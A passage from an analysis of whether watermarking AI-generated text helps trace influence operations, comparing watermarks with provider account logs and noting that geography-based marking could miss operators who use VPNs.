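The cases suggest that a watermark would add little to what a provider already knows. OpenAI's records connect a text to an account, its instructions and everything else generated through it, while the company's detector can show only that an OpenAI model was involved. The main advantage of a watermark is that it stays in the published text. If a provider has deleted its logs by the time an investigation begins, the watermark may be the only direct evidence of where an article came from. It could also help journalists,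 researchers and platforms, who have the text but not the logs.

Goldstein and Lohn suggest giving suspicious users unique watermarks, which would let an outsider link accounts like those in the Navalny campaign. But the provider would have to suspect a user before the posts appeared, and could probably learn more from that user's logs.

Operators may also avoid the new marking unintentionally. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the people behind the Latin American think tank connected through virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. If OpenAI uses apparent location to decide which text to mark, an operator who appears to be in New York would receive unmarked text.

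Case reports will become a fairer test of watermarking as more marked text accumulates. The most convincing evidence that marking everyone's text is worthwhile would be a case where a journalist or platform used a watermark to find a network before the provider noticed it. A case where the watermark only confirmed what account records had already shown would be much weaker evidence.
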